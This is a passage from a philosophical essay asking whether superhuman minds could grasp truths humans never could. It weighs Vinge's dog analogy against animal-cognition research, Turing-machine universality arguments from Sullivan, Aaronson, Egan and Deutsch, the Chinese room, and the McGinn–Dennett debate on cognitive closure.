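A dog seems to lack all four abilities where relativity is concerned. It can't follow the theory, so it can't discover it or work out its predictions. It also can't check the theory, because its senses give it no way to tell a correct equation from an incorrect one. Dogs are much better at anticipating the people around them. A dog that sees its owner pick up the lead expects a walk and is usually right, although it couldn't follow the owner's reasons for going out at that hour.

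### What relativity asks of a learner

Special relativity starts from the assumptions that the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves steadily and that everyone measures the same speed for light. Deriving one famous consequence, that moving clocks run slow, takes only school geometry.

Imagine a clock on a train in which a pulse of light travels from a mirror on the floor to a mirror on the ceiling, at a height h. A passenger sees the pulse go straight up at the speed of light, c, so each tick takes a time t₀ = h/c. A person on the platform sees the whole clock move sideways at speed v while the pulse rises, so for her the pulse follows a longer, slanting path. Light can't go faster to make up the difference, so the tick must take a longer time, t. During that time the clock moves a distance vt and the pulse travels ct. By Pythagoras' theorem,

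(ct)² = h² + (vt)²

and since h = ct₀, this gives

t = t₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

If the train moves at 60% of the speed of light, each tick takes 1.25 times as long for the person on the platform as for the passenger.

A learner needs symbols for this, because v stands for any speed and the steps depend on rules for handling it. Dogs have some of what this requires. IEET's *Making Dogs Smarter Than Humans* reports, citing the psychologist Stanley Coren, that an average dog understands about 165 words and the smartest dogs about 250. *Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents* (Pilley and Reid, 2011) describes how a dog named Chaser was taught the names of 1,022 toys over three years. Pilley later found that Chaser could use word order to work out which toy to take to which other toy. *Neural evidence for referential understanding of object words in dogs* (Boros and colleagues, 2024)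 reports recordings of brain activity in 18 dogs whose owners named a toy and then showed them either that toy or a different one. The dogs' brains responded differently to the wrong toy, which suggests that the word had made them expect a particular object. But all these words stand for things that a dog can fetch or do, whereas v is not the name of any object.

The learner also has to handle two frames of reference, the train's and the platform's. Dogs can relate their own position to their surroundings. Benediktová and colleagues (2020), in *Magnetic alignment enhances homing efficiency of hunting dogs*, put GPS collars on 27 dogs and recorded more than 600 trips through forests. Some dogs returned along their outward track. Others took a new route, usually starting with a run of about 20 metres along the north–south axis, apparently to get their bearings. Each dog needed only one correct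 account of where it was, whereas the light clock requires two accounts that give different durations for the same pulse, and a rule for converting one into the other.

Finally, nobody has ever ridden a train at 60% of the speed of light, so the learner has to suppose something that isn't true and work out what would follow. There is more evidence about this ability in apes than in dogs, and it conflicts. In *Children's and Apes' Preparatory Responses to Two Mutually Exclusive Possibilities*, Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf (2016) dropped a treat into a forked tube with two exits. The eight apes and the two-year-old children tended to hold a hand under only one exit, while most four-year-olds covered both from the start. In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, Engelmann and colleagues (2023) gave chimpanzees two pieces of food to guard against a human thief. The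 chimpanzees protected both pieces more often when they couldn't tell which one the thief would go for. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo*, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye (2026) pretended to pour juice into two cups and then to empty one. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed about two times in three to the cup that still held pretend juice.

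So premise 1 looks safe, since nobody expects a dog to follow the light clock argument. Animals have at least the beginnings of each ability, but they seem unable to develop these abilities and use them together. The evidence therefore doesn't point to one missing part that would explain why a dog fails.

### Whether more time would help

Nobody can give a dog a thousand years to grasp relativity, so the evidence for premise 2 is indirect. A dog's brain is not noticeably slower than ours. Its nerve cells work in the same way and at much the same pace, and a dog catches a ball about as quickly as a person does.

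The world has something like 700 million dogs or more, and together they accumulate a thousand years of experience about every 45 seconds. Dogs have also lived with humans for at least 14,000 years, and none has learned arithmetic from us. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because each dog starts almost from nothing and dies after a dozen years or so, while Vinge's dog would keep whatever it learned. Humans wouldn't have arrived at relativity either if each generation had started again from nothing.

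Training experiments are a better test, because researchers can give an animal far more practice than a person needs and see whether it catches up. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind et al., 2023) describes an attempt to teach bonobos to tell apart two stimuli shown in one order from the same two in the reverse order. The bonobos still hadn't learned the difference after more than 2,000 trials, while people solved the same task almost at once. More training may not help a bonobo much if it can't keep track of which of two things came first, and a derivation is a long series of steps whose order matters.

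Ferrigno and colleagues (2020) obtained a different result in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*. Their participants touched symbols on a screen in a nested order, like brackets within brackets. Many researchers had thought that only humans could form such structures. Children of three to five and adults from the United States and Bolivia spontaneously extended the pattern to new symbols. Monkeys did so too, but they needed more time and extra exposure to the pattern.

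So even consistent failure doesn't show that an animal has reached a permanent limit. Animals have overcome some apparent limits with practice, while others have remained after a great deal of it. Relativity is so far beyond a dog that it would be very surprising if practice were enough, and premise 2 is probably true. But the cause given in that premise is "the kind of mind a dog has", and researchers disagree about what that means. Each of their main explanations has a different consequence for minds above ours.

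### Culture, a new kind of thought, or more capacity

One explanation is that people are mainly better at learning from one another. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two amounts, and others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

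| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks involving objects, but about twice as well on social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that human children have special skills for taking part in a culture, and that taking part then gives them much of their other cognitive ability. Some primatologists objected that humans ran all the tests, so only the children were tested by their own species. The children were also very young. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, so the results show where the difference starts but not how large it becomes.

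If culture explains most of the gap, then Vinge's comparison is unfair, because it sets a lone dog against people who have inherited several thousand years of mathematics. Premise 3 also becomes weaker. Minds that shared knowledge better than we do would soon have far more of it, but we could in principle still learn what they knew. Catching up would take more than a day or two, but we would be like Mark Twain, who could learn about a later age, rather than the goldfish, which could not.

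Culture can't be the whole explanation, though. Dogs follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do, and millions of them live with people who could try to teach them. They learn a good deal about food, doors and moods, but they don't learn geometry.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's Mistake*, argued instead that human minds differ from animal minds in kind. Animals notice relations between things they perceive, such as one object being larger than another. On their view, only humans can treat such a relation as a structure with roles that quite different things might fill. They cite pigeons, which can learn to peck one button when a screen shows sixteen identical icons and another when it shows sixteen different ones. But the pigeons do worse as the number of icons falls, and have great trouble with only two. This suggests that they respond to how varied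 the screen looks, since anyone who had the idea of "same" would find two icons the easiest case.

This explanation gives premises 1 and 2 their strongest support. Understanding the light clock requires seeing the passenger and the person on the platform as two observers in the same role, and a mind that can't represent roles would get no further in a thousand years than in one. But the explanation gives premise 3 the least support. For the relation to repeat, there would have to be a form of thought as far beyond our use of roles and symbols as that use is beyond a pigeon's perception. Nobody has described one, but that isn't strong evidence against it, since we could hardly expect to describe a form of thought we don't have.

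It's also possible that such a step happens only once. Foresight Institute quotes von Neumann's conjecture that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build ever more complex successors. The essay suggests that intelligence may have a similar threshold, which a mind must cross "to get into the game at all". If people have crossed it and dogs haven't, the difference between us is enormous, but it isn't evidence for or against a second threshold.

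Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (2024) offered a third explanation in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They argued that experiments which seem to reveal special human abilities usually fail to distinguish them from a greater general capacity to take in, hold and combine information. They thought that a large enough difference in degree would produce differences in kind. The light clock shows how this might work. Its main equation relates four quantities, and a mind that can hold only two at once won't understand it at all.

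Counts of brain cells partly support this idea. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder et al., 2017) reports about 430 million cortical neurons in a mixed-breed dog and about 630 million in a golden retriever. A human cortex has around 16 billion, or about thirty times as many. But other researchers estimate that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion, more than twice the human number, and pilot whales aren't known to have developed any physics. The evidence within dogs is also mixed. *Absolute brain size predicts dog breed differences in executive function* (Horschler et al., 2019) analyzed results from more than 7,000 dogs of 74 breeds. Breeds with larger brains had better short-term memory and more self-control, but brain size had no consistent relationship with the dogs' other abilities.

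The capacity explanation is the most favourable to premise 3. If evolution got from animals to us by adding capacity, then adding more might lead to something beyond us, and engineers know how to add memory to a machine. A mind with thirty times our capacity might work with ideas that have too many connected parts for any person to hold in mind at once. But people already get round the limits of their memory by writing things down, which no dog can do. If notes can make up for a shortage of capacity, then we could still follow the larger mind's ideas, though slowly.

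The truth probably includes something from each of these explanations. Extra capacity may have made symbols possible, and symbols made culture far more powerful. None of the explanations makes speed the cause of the dog's failure, so premise 2 is consistent with all three. Premise 3, however, is plausible if the difference between dogs and humans is one of capacity, doubtful if it is one of culture, and undecided if our ancestors acquired a new kind of thought.

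### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Another difficulty with using animals is that dogs don't have language, so a critic can say that the great divide is between creatures with language and creatures without it. If so, two minds with language might never be related as people are to dogs. Robin Hanson made a similar objection in 1998, arguing that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem to have no abstract understanding of anything.

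The philosopher Thomas Nagel had already published a version that avoids the problem. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he considered adults with a permanent mental age of nine. Such people can talk, count and ask questions, but Nagel held that they could never understand Maxwell's equations, general relativity or Gödel's theorem. He then imagined higher beings who were related to us as we are to these people, and who could truly say that there are things we can't even conceive. If the higher beings didn't exist but everything else stayed the same, it would still be true that there are things we can't conceive.

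Nagel wanted to show that reality may extend beyond anything we could think of, whether or not anyone else can think of it. His argument therefore requires only that such truths exist, while Vinge's also requires minds that know them and act on them. Nagel made a similar claim in his later book *Mind and Cosmos*, writing that the truth may be beyond our reach because of our "intrinsic cognitive limitations", and not merely because of the stage human knowledge has reached (quoted in The Marginalian, 2012). Of these two limits, only the cognitive one is an intelligence gap.

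A reader of the website AskPhilosophers doubted that the example involved an intrinsic limit. Nine-year-olds are very clever, the reader wrote, and seem to lack only the time and the information to learn Maxwell's equations before they turn ten. The reader asked whether someone who kept a nine-year-old's brain forever, and went on learning, might eventually understand them. Maitzen (2013) didn't defend the example but argued that we understand things with our brains, that our brains have a finite capacity to store information and to calculate, and that it would be odd if their capacity to understand had no limit. He also distinguished complete from partial understanding, arguing that nobody completely understands even an ordinary car, because there are infinitely many facts about it, including its exact mass to every decimal place. He said only that there may be things we can't understand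 even in part.

The reader's question is partly one of fact. Ordinary nine-year-olds can later learn physics, but their brains change in the meantime, so they can't settle it. Adults with intellectual disabilities would be closer to Nagel's case, but finding out what they could learn would take decades of patient, expert teaching, which few have had. Nagel's claim is plausible, but he treated it as more certain than it is.

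A second problem is that the example may tell us little about minds above ours. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, pointed out that the most intelligent people may simply have better copies of the same brain design as the least intelligent, since harmful mutations could account for much of the variation. She compared people to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which can barely move. A car with a broken fuel tank is slow, but it contains nearly everything that makes a fast car fast, and a mechanic could fix it in an afternoon. The slow car is no evidence that anyone could design a car much faster than the best ones in the yard.

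Grace was writing about how quickly AI would pass through the human range, but her point also applies to Nagel. If his nine-year-olds differ from other adults because something interrupted their brains' usual development, the example shows what happens when part of our design is missing. It doesn't show that adding to the complete design could have a similar effect. The example still partly answers Hanson's objection. If Nagel was right about what these people could learn, language and some capacity for abstract thought aren't enough to let a mind grasp every truth.

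### One known jump

Even if every claim about dogs is correct, the argument relies on the only great jump in understanding we know of, from animals to people, and one jump can't show that there is another. Most traits don't keep producing jumps of that size. Bats evolved echolocation and then improved it, but biologists don't expect a further sense as far beyond echolocation as echolocation is beyond deafness.

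Hutter's worm example seems to help here because it makes the jump to humans the latest in a series, but it's not clear that the earlier steps were of the same kind. A dog can learn where its owner keeps the biscuits and a worm can't, so some things are beyond the worm. But the dog isn't following an explanation that the worm can't follow. If grasping a truth means following an explanation of it, then neither animal does, and the series has only one step, from minds that can follow no explanations to minds that can follow some.

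The usual reply is that we have no reason to think human intelligence is the highest possible. Hutter saw no good argument that humans are close to the limit of biological intelligence, let alone the limit for machines, and thought it plausible by extrapolation that much more intelligent minds are possible. He couldn't rule out that people are already nearly as good at achieving their goals as anything could be, but he doubted it. Bostrom gave a reason for the same doubt in *Superintelligence*. Evolution raised intelligence gradually, and our ancestors started a technological civilisation as soon as they were able to, so we are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have done it. The human brain also had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, limits that don't apply to a data centre.

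Bostrom's point about evolution is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence stops with us, because it shows that there is probably a lot of room above the human level. But premise 3 also requires another break in understanding above that level, beyond which explanations no longer help us. A mind could be far better than ours at finding proofs, designing machines and making plans, and still produce nothing that we couldn't follow if it explained its work. Bostrom's point doesn't bear on whether such a break exists, because a species that has only just become able to build a civilisation might already have the only kind of general understanding there is.

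The lack of a second example is also weak evidence against premise 3. Five million years ago, an observer of life on Earth would have seen no such jump, and would have been wrong to conclude that none was possible. We have now seen one, but we can't infer from it how many there are. The comparison with dogs makes it reasonable to take premise 3 seriously, but whether it is true depends on what ability people gained that dogs lack, and whether that ability has any limits other than time and memory.

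## The objection that all general minds can understand the same things

Universality is the claim that any mind capable of general abstract reasoning can understand whatever any other mind can, given enough time and memory. On this view, our ancestors crossed a threshold that dogs never reached, and minds above it differ only in speed and memory. No mind could then surpass ours in the way ours surpasses a dog's, so premise 3 of the dog argument would be false and the strong horizon claim would lose its main support.

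The idea comes from the theory of computation, where something like it is a theorem. The people who apply it to minds rely on that theorem to very different degrees, and some rely on it more than is justified.

### What a universal machine does

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, which is as long as the work requires. Each square of the tape holds one symbol from a fixed alphabet. At any moment the machine reads one square and is in one of a finite number of internal states. Given that symbol and state, a fixed table of rules determines which symbol the machine writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next.

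A very short table is enough to add one to a binary number. The machine starts at the rightmost digit. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square left. If it finds a 0 or an empty square, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011, which is eleven, it changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1, and stops at 1100, which is twelve. Anyone who can tell 1 from 0 and left from right could do the same without knowing that the marks stand for numbers.

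Turing proved that some of these machines are universal. A universal machine has one fixed table, but it can carry out the steps of any other Turing machine and reach the same result. To do this, it reads from its tape a coded description of the other machine, followed by that machine's input. The table can be small. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) starts from a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, which needs at most 30 rules.

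The theorem covers only Turing machines. The Church–Turing thesis extends it to every procedure that anyone could carry out mechanically. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea, but every serious attempt to define one has led to the same set of computations. Applying the theorem to minds also requires assuming that a computer could reproduce whatever a brain does, which people who expect superintelligent computers have little reason to reject.

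Humans are universal too, in a limited sense. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) says a universal computer needs unbounded memory, a way to store both data and instructions, and a way for the instructions to control the computation. People who can follow verbal instructions have everything except the unbounded memory, and theirs usually runs out "pretty quickly". Real computers are limited in the same way. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that no physical machine has room for every algorithm a Turing machine could run. The comparison is therefore between minds that would all be universal if they had unlimited external memory.

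Turing's theorem guarantees that an emulation is possible and that it gets the right answer, but it puts no limit on how long the emulation takes. It also doesn't imply that the emulator understands anything, as the adding machine suggests.

### Four arguments for a threshold

Damien Sullivan wrote his version on a mailing list, in reply to Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligent "Powers" would be beyond our comprehension, and it appeared among the 1998 comments on Vinge. Sullivan borrowed a picture from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a tree of provable statements branches out inside a square that contains all truths. He used the tree to represent everything people have learned so far, and imagined a newborn Power that found every branch obvious. The Power would quickly explore several more layers of branches, but it would still be inside the square, and a broad-minded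 person with enough time might well follow it there.

The picture makes this look easier than it is, because the square also contains the branches that no dog will ever reach. Sullivan needed a reason to think that people can reach branches that dogs can't, and he used Turing's work to supply it. He wrote that many people seem to be universal Turing machines, or can act like them. We would then differ from a Power as a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory differs from one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be like that between any computer and a wristwatch. He concluded that all "undamaged human beings" and other sentient creatures can comprehend the same things. He called this thesis very vague, and admitted that if it was wrong he might never know.

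Hanson's argument in the same collection relies less on Turing. He noted that our best theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between fairly general systems and much more restricted ones, and that human language is one of the general ones. How well one mind understands another would then depend mainly on whether it can understand abstractly and how much it knows about minds. He saw little reason to think that the concepts behind a new kind of mind would be impossible to explain to us, and pointed out how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

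Hanson also applied the claim to groups. One person may be able to handle only so much complexity, he wrote, but humanity as a whole has no such limit, because groups already understand things that no single member does. It's unclear who understands in such a case. Engineers who each know one part of an airliner can together build and repair it, but if a superhuman plan depended on how a million parts fitted together, a million specialists might each understand their own part and still not understand the plan.

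In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson likened the dog comparison to the mistaken expectation that some device would go as far beyond Turing machines as they go beyond finite automata. A finite automaton has states and rules but no tape to write on. It can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but it can't check whether a string of opening brackets of any length is followed by the same number of closing brackets, because it can count only up to a fixed number. A Turing machine has a tape, which removes that limit. Adding more tapes, more symbols or a faster mechanism doesn't let it compute anything new. "There is a ceiling to computational expressive power," Aaronson wrote, and above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other. If minds are like that, people could understand history after a singularity, but only by playing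 it in "extreme slow motion".

This is a good answer to anyone who infers a second great jump from the first, but it is weaker evidence that no second jump exists. Mathematicians have defined machines more powerful than Turing's, such as one with an oracle that reveals whether any given program will ever stop. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mentions such models, though nobody knows how to build one. A more serious problem is that a human brain without paper is also a finite automaton, since it has a finite number of states. Dogs and people differ in what they can do with a tape, which is a difference the theorem's categories don't capture.

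Aaronson later stated his view as the conjecture that for every AI that can physically exist, there is some number k such that a reasonably intelligent person could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran k times slower. He added that k might be something like 10²⁰. The conjecture allows k to differ between AIs, so there may be no single slowdown that works for all of them.

The science fiction writer Greg Egan gave the most quoted version in an interview with the philosopher Russell Blackford, who posted an extract as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Egan thought there was a limit to how far science could continue what it had done since Copernicus and remove humans from the centre of things, because humans have already crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with anyone else "who has mastered abstract reasoning". His 1988 Amiga could do any calculation that his 2008 iMac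 could, apart from responding to outside events in real time, if he was willing to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that something "broadly similar" applied to minds. He thought billion-year-old aliens would have plenty to tell us, but that we could understand it with enough patience and a very large notebook.

Egan gave another reason, unrelated to Turing, in Blackford's *Aurealis interview 2009* (2010). He said that scientists and mathematicians working with "advanced" concepts are mostly manipulating unfamiliar ideas in fairly simple ways, and that plenty of card games have more complex rules. The light clock supports his claim, since its hardest step is Pythagoras' theorem.

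One reader of the first extract replied that the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, yet Rybka is rated about 400 points higher, enough to outscore Chessmaster about ten to one. The Amiga can match the iMac only after somebody gives it the right software. Likewise, a person who wants to understand an alien would have to acquire the right ideas, and the comparison with computers doesn't show that people can always do that.

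### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, separates the two questions that Egan's comparison combines. He agrees with the others about computation. In *The Deutsch Files II*, he told Naval (2024) that aliens from Alpha Centauri could have faster computers with more memory, "but that's it". He regards this as a fact about physics, open to revision if quantum theory turned out to be wrong.

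But Deutsch thinks that computing something is different from explaining it. His example is a network of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime, with one domino that stays standing if it is. Somebody who knew nothing about prime numbers could trace every collision and correctly predict that this domino will never fall, but they wouldn't know that the reason is that the number is prime. Deutsch also tells a story in which David Hilbert, perhaps the greatest mathematician of his day, heard Einstein lecture on the problem of gravity, then went home and wrote down the equations of general relativity without understanding them.

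Deutsch therefore needs a second kind of universality. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people can explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the main passage, a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if Rees meant our brains are too slow or too small, computers can help us, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees meant a limit that no such help could remove, he was claiming that the world isn't explicable, which Deutsch considered "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Deutsch wrote that if we were willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans could explain, we needn't have abandoned the myth of Persephone.

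The second half of the dilemma fails, because something can have an explanation that humans can't understand. The microbes that make a dog's vaccination necessary are natural, and people can explain them, but not to the dog. Deutsch's remark about Persephone works better as advice. Anybody could protect a bad theory by declaring its explanation too deep for humans, so we shouldn't accept that excuse for any particular puzzle, but this doesn't show that humans can understand everything.

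Deutsch also guessed that every true AI would be a universal explainer, and so a person of the same basic kind as us. He noted that other levels of universality were conceivable, and he only "tentatively" assumed that none existed.

The science journalist John Horgan thought Rees's view was the more scientific one. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, he argued that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes or protein folding. This is only a weak reason to expect limits, since physicists understand a good deal about black holes anyway. An ability that evolved for toolmaking and gossip could turn out to be general, much as a computer bought for payroll can also play chess.

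### A dog that runs a calculus program

Yudkowsky replied that arguments from Turing machines prove too much. Some people could learn to carry out the steps of a universal machine, he wrote, although nobody could teach them linear algebra. He had little doubt that somebody could train a chimpanzee to simulate a human brain, given infinite time and paper. A well-trained, immortal dog could likewise simulate Mathematica, a program that does integral calculus, without knowing any calculus.

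A dog could plausibly learn to run the 15-state machine, which needs at most 30 rules. A trainer could lay out a long row of tiles, each with a black side and a white side, and put one of 15 toys beside the current tile to show the machine's state. For each combination of toy and colour, the dog would have to learn whether to turn the tile over, which toy to fetch next, and whether to take it to the left or the right. A dog that can learn the names of a thousand toys might manage 30 such responses. It wouldn't need to remember anything between steps, because the tiles and the toy would hold all the information. If the trainer set up the tiles correctly and kept adding more at the ends, the dog would eventually compute any integral that Mathematica can.

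Anyone who argues for universality from emulation therefore has to decide whether emulating a mind counts as understanding it. If it does, dogs can understand calculus, and there's no threshold between dogs and people. If it doesn't, our ability to emulate a superhuman mind is no evidence that we could understand one.

Lewandowski and colleagues' results show the same difficulty with machines. They translated the 15-state machine into an equivalent system of 1,857 rules, and found a prompt that made one of Meta's Llama 4 language models carry out every rule correctly. With unlimited room to write, the model can therefore perform any computation. They then tried untrained networks with random weights, training only two small translators, one to turn the rules' symbols into inputs for the network and one to turn its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, these networks also carried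 out all 1,857 rules. Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that training makes a language model's computational power easier to use, rather than creating it. Universality can't be what enables a trained network to explain relativity when a random one produces gibberish, because both are universal.

Defenders can point out that the dog depends on a trainer to arrange the tiles, while people write programs for themselves. But a person emulating a superhuman mind would also need someone to supply the program. People are special because they can often understand what a program does and why it works, and Turing's theorem doesn't cover that ability.

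### The person with the notebook

The person with Egan's notebook is in much the same position as the man in the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a large rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules for writing other shapes, and passes the results back. The rules are so good that the people outside think he knows Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. Critics often respond with the systems reply, which says that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't.

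It hardly matters for Egan's argument whether Searle or his critics are right, because either way a person who emulates a superhuman mind with a pencil understands no more than before. On Searle's view, the emulation produces no understanding anywhere, and on his critics' view, it produces a superhuman mind that understands a great deal.

Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that "my pencil and I are more clever than I", which seems to favour the notebook. But a contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* pointed out that Einstein used his pencil to aid his memory and catch errors, and the important results went back into his brain, where he could reason further with them. In an emulation, only the next symbol to write goes back. The contributor added that a kindergarten child could learn the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic, but wouldn't know why anyone would want to do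 them and couldn't work them out again after forgetting them.

An emulation could still help if the person asked the superhuman mind running in the notebook to explain itself in terms that people can follow. But then any understanding would come from the explanation, and asking the original mind would be much quicker.

### What "in principle" costs

Suppose a machine takes 10¹⁵ steps a second and a person with a pencil takes one. The person would need 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years without sleep, to reproduce one second of the machine's work. If every step adds a symbol and a page holds 2,000 symbols, the notebook would be about 25,000 kilometres thick, roughly twice the diameter of the Earth. At Aaronson's slowdown of 10²⁰, reproducing one second of the AI's thought would take more than three trillion years, or about 230 times the present age of the universe.

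*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* treats such practical limits as decisive. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, so a machine that could hold a trillion would seem to us to have infinite capacity. In practice, we would fail to understand some of its explanations, just as a finite automaton fails to match long rows of brackets, even if infinite time would put us in the same class as the machine.

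Whether these figures refute universality depends on which horizon claim is meant. A claim that people could never know a certain thing, in any circumstances, has to hold even for people with unlimited time. But if the question is what people will actually understand after the singularity, anything that takes 32 million years can be ignored. Vinge's thought experiment also limits the time, since it gives the dog only a thousand years.

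The figures also weaken the case for universality less than they seem to, because emulating a machine is an extremely slow way to learn what it does. Programmers don't study a chess engine by doing its arithmetic by hand. The better defence of universality is that people could learn what a greater mind knows without repeating its steps.

### Whether every person is above the threshold

Sullivan's thesis covered only "undamaged" human beings, which leaves open who counts as undamaged. Plenty of people never learn linear algebra, and some would probably fail however long they tried. Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds are an imaginary example of such people. If the threshold lies somewhere within humanity, its defenders should be able to say roughly where. It would be odd if a person just above it could understand everything that any mind can, while a slightly less able person couldn't. If there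 is no threshold and ability increases gradually, the most able people may not be at the top of the scale.

Defenders have two answers. The first is that most people who fail to learn some mathematics lack interest, patience or a good teacher, and would get further with a longer life and better lessons. This is surely true of many people, though nobody knows how many.

The other answer is that a small difference in reliability can make a large difference to how long a chain of reasoning someone can complete. Someone who makes a mistake in one step out of every hundred has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of getting through a thousand-step derivation without a mistake. If they learn to check each step and catch 99 of every hundred mistakes, their error rate falls to one step in 10,000, and their chance of finishing correctly rises to about 90%. A second, equally effective round of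 checking would let them complete derivations a hundred times longer with the same success rate. So a threshold could be quite sharp even though the abilities behind it vary smoothly, and some people could be below it.

This makes the threshold believable, but it is a threshold for checking results, and universality requires understanding them. A student can confirm that each line of a long proof follows from earlier lines and still have no idea why the theorem is true. Mathematicians complain about this in each other's proofs.

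### Explanations in place of emulations

Explanations are usually far shorter than what they explain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) builds on the view that understanding something partly means compressing it. A complete record of a swinging pendulum could list its position at a million moments. Someone with the pendulum's equation and starting position can recover the whole list and extend it into the future. Not every compression helps, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. But a mind that works by general principles, and hasn't just memorised its answers, has already compressed a good deal and might be able to pass on the principles.

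Notation can then make an explanation small enough to think about. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electromagnetism in twenty equations. About twenty years later, Oliver Heaviside rewrote the core of it as four, using symbols for whole fields in place of their separate components. A physics student today learns the four and can see relationships among them that are very hard to see among the twenty. The student can do this with a memory no larger than Maxwell's because each symbol stands for more.

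This also partly answers another of Egan's readers, who objected that understanding requires modeling many relationships at once, so a mind with too little working memory can't achieve it through a long series of single steps. A good notation turns many relationships into one, and people can repeat the process by making new symbols out of old ones. Nobody has shown that this can go on forever. It works when a subject has parts that people can understand separately and then treat as units, and a superhuman plan might not divide up that way.

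A counting argument shows that short explanations aren't always available. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ descriptions that are at least ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can have such a description. The facts that scientists study mostly do have short explanations, which is why science works, but it would be surprising if everything useful to a superhuman mind came in a form that a person could learn in forty years.

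### McGinn, Dennett and Davidson

Philosophers had argued over limits on human thought for decades before they had reason to think about superintelligence. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) count Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor, Nagel and Colin McGinn among the pessimists, who hold that some truths will always be closed to us. McGinn gave the idea its usual name, cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. He wrote that things closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and things closed to a monkey may be open to us. He believed that the explanation of consciousness is closed to us, although it involves nothing mysterious in itself.

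In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book, Daniel Dennett (1991) accepted that some phenomena may be beyond human understanding forever, but thought McGinn had given no good reason to put consciousness among them. He doubted that our brains could grasp even long division without pencil and paper, and complained that McGinn had ignored the new concepts that computers were making available. He was also unimpressed by McGinn's example of a monkey that can't grasp the concept of an electron. The monkey can't understand questions about electrons either, and it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit", whereas we do understand questions about consciousness. Dennett challenged McGinn to produce a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely can't understand the answer.

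Dennett also used Chomsky's and Fodor's views against them. Both had praised the human ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. If we can understand all of them, he asked, why not the ones that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness? But people can understand all sentences only in principle, since most are far too long to read. Mathematics has something close to the case Dennett asked for. Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that, in a given system of axioms, some fairly short statements have only absurdly long proofs. A person could understand such a statement but never finish reading its proof. A stronger set of axioms can allow a short proof, so these cases don't show that anything is permanently beyond our understanding, but they do show that understanding a question doesn't guarantee understanding its answer.

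Dennett's point that monkeys aren't baffled by electrons matters for the event horizon thesis, and it's less comforting than he intended. If it's correct, people can probably make progress on most questions they're able to ask. But anything closed to us in the way electrons are closed to monkeys would involve questions that had never occurred to us, so we wouldn't be baffled by it either.

"Understanding" can also mean two things in this dispute, being able to represent a part of the world or finding it intuitive, and Maarten Boudry has accused McGinn of confusing them. Physicists have a theory of quantum particles that makes extremely accurate predictions, yet many of them find the particles' behaviour baffling. Horgan used quantum mechanics as evidence that science is reaching the limits of our minds, but it shows only that we may not find intuitive what we can represent. A correct theory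 is good enough for most purposes, including forecasting, even if it feels strange.

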